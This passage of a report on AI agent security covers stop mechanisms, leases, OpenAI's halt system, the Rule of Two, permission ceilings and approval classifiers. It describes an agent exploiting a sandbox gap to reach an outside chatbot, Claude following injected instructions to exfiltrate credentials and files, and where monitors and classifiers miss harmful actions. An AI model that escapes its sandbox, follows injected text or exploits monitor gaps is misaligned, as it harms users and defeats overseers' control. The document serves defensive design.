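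The list is one of several places where OpenClaw relied on the model's cooperation. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the program's code as it stood on 5 March 2026 and found these gaps:

- A file called `SOUL.md` holds the limits on the agent's behaviour. The program adds it to the prompt at every model call and relies on the model to respect it, with no hard-coded check on tool calls.
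- The program did not issue tokens limited to the privileges that a task needs.
- Plugins declared their own permissions, and nothing compared the declaration with what the plugin did.
- The logs were in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.
- Isolation through Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, was available but off by default.

Ge read the code but did not attack a running copy, and OpenClaw may have closed some of these gaps since. In the version Ge examined, though, a line in `SOUL.md` such as "never delete my photos" was only a request to the model and did not limit its tools.

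The person who decides whether to stop an agent relies on logs. Ge proposes a log that programs can only add to, backed in production by storage that allows each record to be written once. OpenAI recommended similar write-once storage for the transcripts of agents in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Logs can also lose records without an attacker. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, it lost 9.7% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.3%. Making each program wait its turn eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

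### Stop orders when the agent starts every exchange

Protecting the stop function conflicts with pull-only design. An agent that checks for orders every 30 minutes may keep working for up to 30 minutes after its owner orders it to stop. Checking every minute shortens the delay, but the owner still relies on the agent's program to receive the order, and an attacker can prevent that by cutting the connection.

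A stop channel is a push channel that accepts only one kind of message, a signed order from the owner's server to stop a particular run. The host program halts the run without showing the order to the model, and it discards anything else that arrives. An injected instruction cannot get in this way because the channel accepts no free text. To avoid accepting connections from outside, the host program can open the connection itself and keep it open.

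A lease reverses the default. It is a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it, so the owner stops the agent by no longer renewing. Before each step, the host program checks that the lease is still valid. If the lease lasts *L* minutes and a step takes at most *s* minutes, the longest delay is

$$D_{\max}=L+s$$

Suppose a server renews an agent's 5-minute lease at 12:00 and the owner decides to stop the agent a second later. The agent can start its last step just before 12:05. As long as the host program cuts off any step that runs longer than 2 minutes, that step ends by 12:07, so the delay is at most 7 minutes.

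With steps of up to 2 minutes, and ignoring the seconds that a message takes to arrive, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Longest delay if the connection works | Longest delay if an attacker cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for orders every 30 minutes | 32 minutes | No limit |
| Stop channel | 2 minutes | No limit |
| 5-minute lease | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Stop channel and 5-minute lease | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |

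A lease also fits a pull-only design, because the host program can request each renewal and the server's reply needs to contain only a signed expiry time. The signing key and the host program's clock both have to be out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, the agent could renew its own lease or set the clock back to extend its permission.

With a lease, an ordinary network fault can stop the agent. If the program requests renewal every 2 minutes, a 5-minute lease lapses after two failed attempts in a row. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, this would happen about once every two weeks. If the program requests renewal every 90 seconds, the lease lapses only after three failures in a row, which would happen about once every three years. Real faults tend to last longer than one attempt, so interruptions are likely to be more frequent than this.

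Stop orders can also differ in how they treat work already under way. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a person can control a running test from another terminal. According to UK AISI's *Control Channel*, "drain" stops new work and lets current work finish, while "pause" stops new work and can also hold current work. An agent halfway through moving a folder may do less damage if it finishes, but one copying customer records to a stranger should stop at once. Irregular recommends that when a platform ends an agent's session for breaking its limits, the platform should also ensure a safe shutdown and hand over unfinished tasks.

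A script that the agent left running, or a job it scheduled on another machine, can continue after the model is stopped. The agent's credentials should therefore expire with its lease, so that a leftover script can no longer issue refunds. Ge proposes tokens for agents with strict limits on lifetime and scope.

### Who could abuse a stop channel

A rival could try to halt a shop's agent on the busiest day of the year, and a burglar could try to switch off an agent that watches for break-ins. Requiring a signature on stop orders keeps strangers from issuing them. Including the run's ID and the time in each signed order lets the agent reject an old one that someone has recorded and sent again.

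Strict authentication has its own danger, because the manager may have lost the key on the day the agent goes wrong. Suppose a doubtful order has probability *p* of being genuine, ignoring a genuine order costs *H*, and obeying a false one costs *D*. Obeying is cheaper on average when

$$p>\frac{D}{D+H}$$

If obeying a false stop order costs the shop $200 in delayed tickets and ignoring a genuine one costs $20,000, the shop should obey any stop order that is more than about 1% likely to be genuine. This supports letting any employee stop the agent but only the owner restart it. Repeated false stops can still do real damage, so the owner should be able to see who sent each order.

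The calculation changes when stopping the agent is dangerous. If the agent screens payments for fraud, thieves benefit while it is off, and *D* may be larger than *H*. Such a system needs a safe state to fall back on, such as holding payments until a person has checked them.

False alarms and attackers can both trigger automatic stops. Ge calculates that if 1% of tool calls are attacks, only 22.7% of the calls that the best locally run judge model blocks would be attacks. If every blocked call stopped the agent, more than three quarters of the stops would interrupt legitimate work. An attacker could also trigger a stop deliberately with a crude injection. When the evidence is weak, a milder response, such as refusing the call and alerting a person, is better than a full stop.

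Whoever runs the lease server can halt every agent that depends on it. If the company that sold the shop its agent holds the stop key for all its customers' agents, an intruder at that company could stop them all at once. The shop can avoid this by running its own small lease server.

### OpenAI's halt system

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that can stop any model workload in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that at most 35 seconds pass between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Every job gets an ID when it starts and sends it with each request to a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the software running the model checks with the Control Room service before it answers. After a person or a monitoring system stops a job, the service refuses permission for its next request.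 The job's code keeps running but gets no more output from any model.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI put the check in the layer that runs the models, rather than in the code of each research job, which researchers write and change often. All research requests pass through that layer, and its code paths are fewer and more uniform. A faulty job therefore cannot disable the stop, just as a plant's ordinary controller should not be able to disable its shutdown system. The stop would not work on a model run outside this layer, so OpenAI continuously searches for such cases.

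The 35-second delay comes from a cache. To handle the volume of requests, the system briefly reuses recent permissions, in effect giving each one a very short lease. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the system denies all requests if Control Room goes down. This protects against an attacker who disables the service, but one outage can halt research across the company. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the rule already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days.

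An incident in September shows that halting a run may take less time than detecting a problem or deciding what to do about it. An agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. People were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If the monitor had triggered a stop with the alert, a 35-second halt would have ended the run within about 16 minutes of the behaviour, with nearly all of that time spent on detection. The monitoring system can now trigger a stop itself, depending on how serious the problem is.

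A shop cannot build Control Room, but it can give its agent separate keys for the model provider and the payment company, and revoke both from an account the agent has no login for. Revoking the model key stops the agent from choosing new steps, and revoking the payment key also stops any script it has left behind from using the payment company.

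## What the limits cost an agent that needs flexible instructions

Nearly every limit that stops an attacker also stops some requests the owner would have welcomed. Polling adds delay, CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies on, and the sandbox in Jing's four-role study refused six of 54 legitimate tasks. Results like these measure utility on a fixed set of tasks, whereas flexibility is the range of legitimate requests an agent can act on without being rebuilt or having to ask its owner. The shop's agent could pay every proper refund and still have little flexibility, because it can't help a customer who wants a lamp engraved.

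### Requests that strict limits block

Suppose someone on the shop's staff finds a published skill for handling returns through a new courier. If the host program loads only reviewed files, the agent can't use the skill until someone reviews it. McKerchar suggests letting the agent draft a new tool's definition and submit it as a proposed change, which automated tests check and a person approves. He expects that review to take hours. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a quicker route for common tools. Some developers keep directories of vetted tools and also let customers add their own, which customers can try in a sandbox before giving them real data.

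Work that other agents delegate is harder to accommodate. A supplier's agent might write that two pallets of lamps are late and ask the shop's agent to move the affected orders to Friday. The steps are in the message, so a planner that isn't allowed to read outside text can't plan them. The shop could have a second agent read the message and report to the main agent, but this helps only if the main agent stays wary of the report. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that if a main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than raw tool output, injected text can become more trusted by passing through the sub-agent.

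Incident response needs flexibility most, because nobody can list in advance the commands that will fix an unexpected fault. For sensitive systems, McKerchar recommends sealed tools, in which a separate process holds the login and makes each network call in a fixed format. He accepts that an agent limited to such tools can't improvise or explore an unfamiliar service. The owner can approve exceptions, but only if someone is available to do it. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that removing permissions nobody has used lately can make matters worse, since an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path.

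Fixed limits also regularly cause problems for agents that do open-ended work with the public. Nylas recommends a fixed list of email recipients for agents that deal with known customers, but not for a sales agent that writes to any prospect, because the list would block valid messages. For the sales agent, it suggests human approval, a check for unusual recipients and a cap on volume, starting at 50 messages an hour and 200 a day.

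### The case for narrow agents and the case against

Some security writers think that a narrow agent is the only responsible kind. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid dangerous combinations entirely, and he says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade by the standards of web security. An attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. Silverlock, who writes for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, argues that most current work tries to make each access decision smarter, when giving the agent less power would leave fewer decisions to make. There is also a moral argument that the shop gains from a flexible agent, while its customers, who never agreed to the risk, bear part of the loss if the agent gives away their addresses.

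The argument against tight limits is that they make an agent useless and that people get around them. McKerchar, who otherwise favours strong controls, says that pilot projects fail when owners over-constrain their agents, and that the abilities people want most are the dangerous ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of OpenAI's coding agent got around its default restrictions. Some switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority wrote a rule allowing every command that began with "python", which permits almost anything. One user had given the agent standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

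Claude Code's users behaved similarly. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Skipping review can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review.

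These are strong arguments against limits that users can switch off, but they apply much less to the shop's refund cap, which no customer or junior employee can remove. Frustrated staff could still set up an unapproved agent, but it would not have the payment key.

A third group wants limits that vary with the task and with what the agent has already read. An agent that has read nothing private can browse freely because it has nothing to leak, and the host program can cut off the agent's outside connections when it opens the customer database. The agent is then restricted only while there is a reason for it. But it is hard to know what each task will need. The Frontier Model Forum lists adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it immediately afterwards, as an open research question. It notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as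 updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One rule of thumb for an agent's owner is to avoid combining the three powers in Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this. Willison counts even showing the user a link as external communication, because the link's address can contain stolen data.

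Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to changing things. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh session should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, by a person or by some other reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

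| Properties | Meta's example | How the owner limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information |
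| B and C | A coding agent with access to production systems | A filter admits only material from known authors |

Willison's rule is too loose for an owner who worries about damage as well as theft. An agent that reads tickets and can delete the shop's order archive, but cannot send anything out, does not have the trifecta. A hostile ticket could still make it delete the archive. The Rule of Two covers this case because deleting files changes state.

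The Rule of Two also has gaps. Anthropic reports that in February 2026, one of its researchers sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's ordinary setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An owner who counts the user's own messages as trusted would have put that session in the permitted B and C row. Memory creates another gap, because one session can read a stranger's post and save a note that a later session with B and C loads. Neither session appears to have all three properties, so an owner has to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input. Meta warns that the rule does not address an agent's mistakes or false statements in its answers.

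Taken literally, both rules are too strict for the shop's support agent, which reads strangers' tickets, sees customers' orders, and sends replies and refunds. The rules count an agent's properties, so a $50 refund to the original card counts the same as an unlimited bank transfer. Meta's examples are less strict. An email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients counts as having just A and B, but Meta gives no threshold for how narrow a power must be before it stops counting. The owner still has to estimate the harm each remaining power could do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests forbidding the full trifecta for higher-risk uses and weighing the loss of usability for other uses.

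Meta also allows an agent to change its pair during a session. It can start with A and C to search the internet, then permanently give up external communication when it accesses internal systems.

### A ceiling on powers for each task

Silverlock developed that one-way switch into a full design, which Cloudflare published in August 2026. An agent, in this design, is a single run of a single task. When the task starts, a program outside the model sets a ceiling on its powers:

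$$C_0 = T\cap U\cap S\cap P, \qquad C_{k+1}\subseteq C_k$$

Here *T* is the set of actions in a template that a person has approved for this kind of task, *U* is what the person or system that started the task may do, *S* is what the agent service may do, and *P* is what the data owners' policies allow. *C*ₖ is what remains after the *k*-th protected event, such as reading confidential data. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet because it can remove powers during a task but never restore them.

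His example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two of the company's ledgers:

1. A scheduler starts the job. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, use a vendor-support operation, and post one structured summary to the finance team's channel.
2. The agent requests the report. The host program holds it back while it withdraws access to the processor and to vendor support. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.
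3. A memo in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the host program refuses. The network would also refuse a direct connection.
4. The agent posts the summary, which can contain only a status and totals, with no free text.

The template originally allowed the support operation because some exceptions need it. But the host program blocks the operation even when the agent finds a genuine exception in the ledgers, so somebody has to authorise a new task. If the new task receives the same confidential data, it starts in the restricted state. Not even a person can lift the restriction from a running task. That protects against a tired approver, but it slows incident response, where each discovery may require a permission that the last one removed.

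Silverlock expects broad policies to deny some harmless actions and wants owners to use those denials to improve later templates. A person has to review each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine. He gives no figures for how often the ratchet blocks legitimate work.

An agent service can have many templates, so the design gives it some flexibility while keeping each run narrow. The design suits the nightly job, which is the same every time. For the shop's tickets, the templates would work like the fixed menu described earlier, and staff would handle any tickets the templates don't cover.

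Silverlock describes serving several people at once with one agent as an unsolved problem. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use an agent in a shared channel. If the agent answers Bob from a source that only Alice may read, it leaks information. If it uses only what both may see, it is less useful to Alice. The agent also leaks information if it saves an answer to Alice's question and reuses it for Bob.

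### How often people approve

Asking a person for approval seems to preserve flexibility because the agent can attempt anything, but it relies on the owner to refuse what is wrong, and people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the rate had reached 97% by August. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness.

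A controlled test is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own at stake, so a developer working on a real project might take more care. But the lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with fatigue.

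The content of an approval prompt matters as well. Some prompts show a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, without its effects. According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans, as in ACE, among the ways to interrupt people less. Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests when shown an ordinary prompt, recommend restating what the user asked for and tying the approval to the exact action.

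Letting users set rules in advance did not solve the problem for Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information:

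| How permission worked | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model's review, then approval of the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Recruitment for this group continued after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. A real user who wants a flexible agent might also welcome some of these actions, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

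In the group that had a model's review, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. A monitor that only flags actions for a person to review can't stop the ones that person approves.

### What automated approval catches and misses

Developers have therefore begun to let a second model refuse actions on its own. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text injected into those results cannot reach it directly. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. In March, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three refusals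 in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937. These included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In the company's illustration of its own use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask about the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

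Detection rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, 52 real overreaching actions (March 2026) | 83% |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (March 2026) | 94.3% |
| Auto mode, Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 93% |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreaching actions | 90.3% |
| Auto-review, injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
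| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous requests | 19% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests written to have a clear purpose but an unclear scope. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without review. When the expected command was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Of the actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

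This result matters because a flexible agent is supposed to handle vague requests. Anthropic found the same weakness in the cases its own classifier missed. The classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. A prompt asking the user to approve that specific action could settle the question, if the user read it.

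Automated approval has still become normal. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. For users who would otherwise approve everything, the change clearly improves safety and saves time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review can be misled and will not provide firm guarantees.

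### Whether to accept a class of requests

Suppose the shop is considering whether its agent should handle special delivery requests without staff. This would save $4,000 a month. Some requests will be hostile. The expected loss is again *npc* (attempts times success rate times cost), so the shop gains on average as long as a month's loss is less than the saving *B*. The damage per success at which it breaks even is

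$$c^{*}=\frac{B}{n\,p}$$

| Hostile requests a month | Chance that each succeeds | Successes a month | Break-even damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.2 | $20,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | $400 |

The first row might describe the shop's experience in a quiet first month. The second is the one to plan for, because attackers choose their targets. Once someone gets the agent to redirect a parcel, they will reuse the wording that worked and may share it. Larger potential gains also attract more attempts and more effort, so *n* and *p* rise with *c*.

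An error in the estimated attack rate matters much less when each successful attack does little damage. If each success can cost $10,000, the shop expects to lose $2,000 a month in the first case and $100,000 in the second. If the host program limits the damage to $100 per success, the expected losses fall to $20 and $1,000, and accepting the requests is profitable in both cases. The shop can choose this limit, but it can only guess at the attack rate.

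A $100 limit on each request doesn't prevent a net loss if enough attacks succeed, since 41 successes would cost the shop more than the $4,000 a month the agent saves. A limit on the total caps the loss whatever *n* and *p* are. The earlier refund cap of $1,000 a day is too high, because it could cost the shop far more in a month than the agent saves. A cap of $130 a day for this class of requests limits the loss to $3,900 in a 30-day month. If attackers use up the cap, staff have to handle the honest requests that follow, which also reduces the saving. But the shop's loss stays small enough for it to test the arrangement.

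The hard part is making sure the cap covers the damage the agent could actually do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. In the guide's example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do, and a cap on payments would not limit that commitment.

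Anthropic had a similar surprise with its Cowork product, which could connect only to approved addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain an attacker's key for that service and instructions to upload the user's files with it. Claude followed the instructions, and the files went to the attacker's account through an approved address. Anthropic now rejects any key that does not belong to the session. It concluded that putting an address on an allowlist grants access to every function available there.

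A cap cannot usefully limit some kinds of damage. The shop cannot take back a customer's address after the agent has disclosed it, even if the day's refunds were small. The shop can let the agent handle delivery requests with access to only the relevant order, and leave requests that need the whole customer database to its staff.
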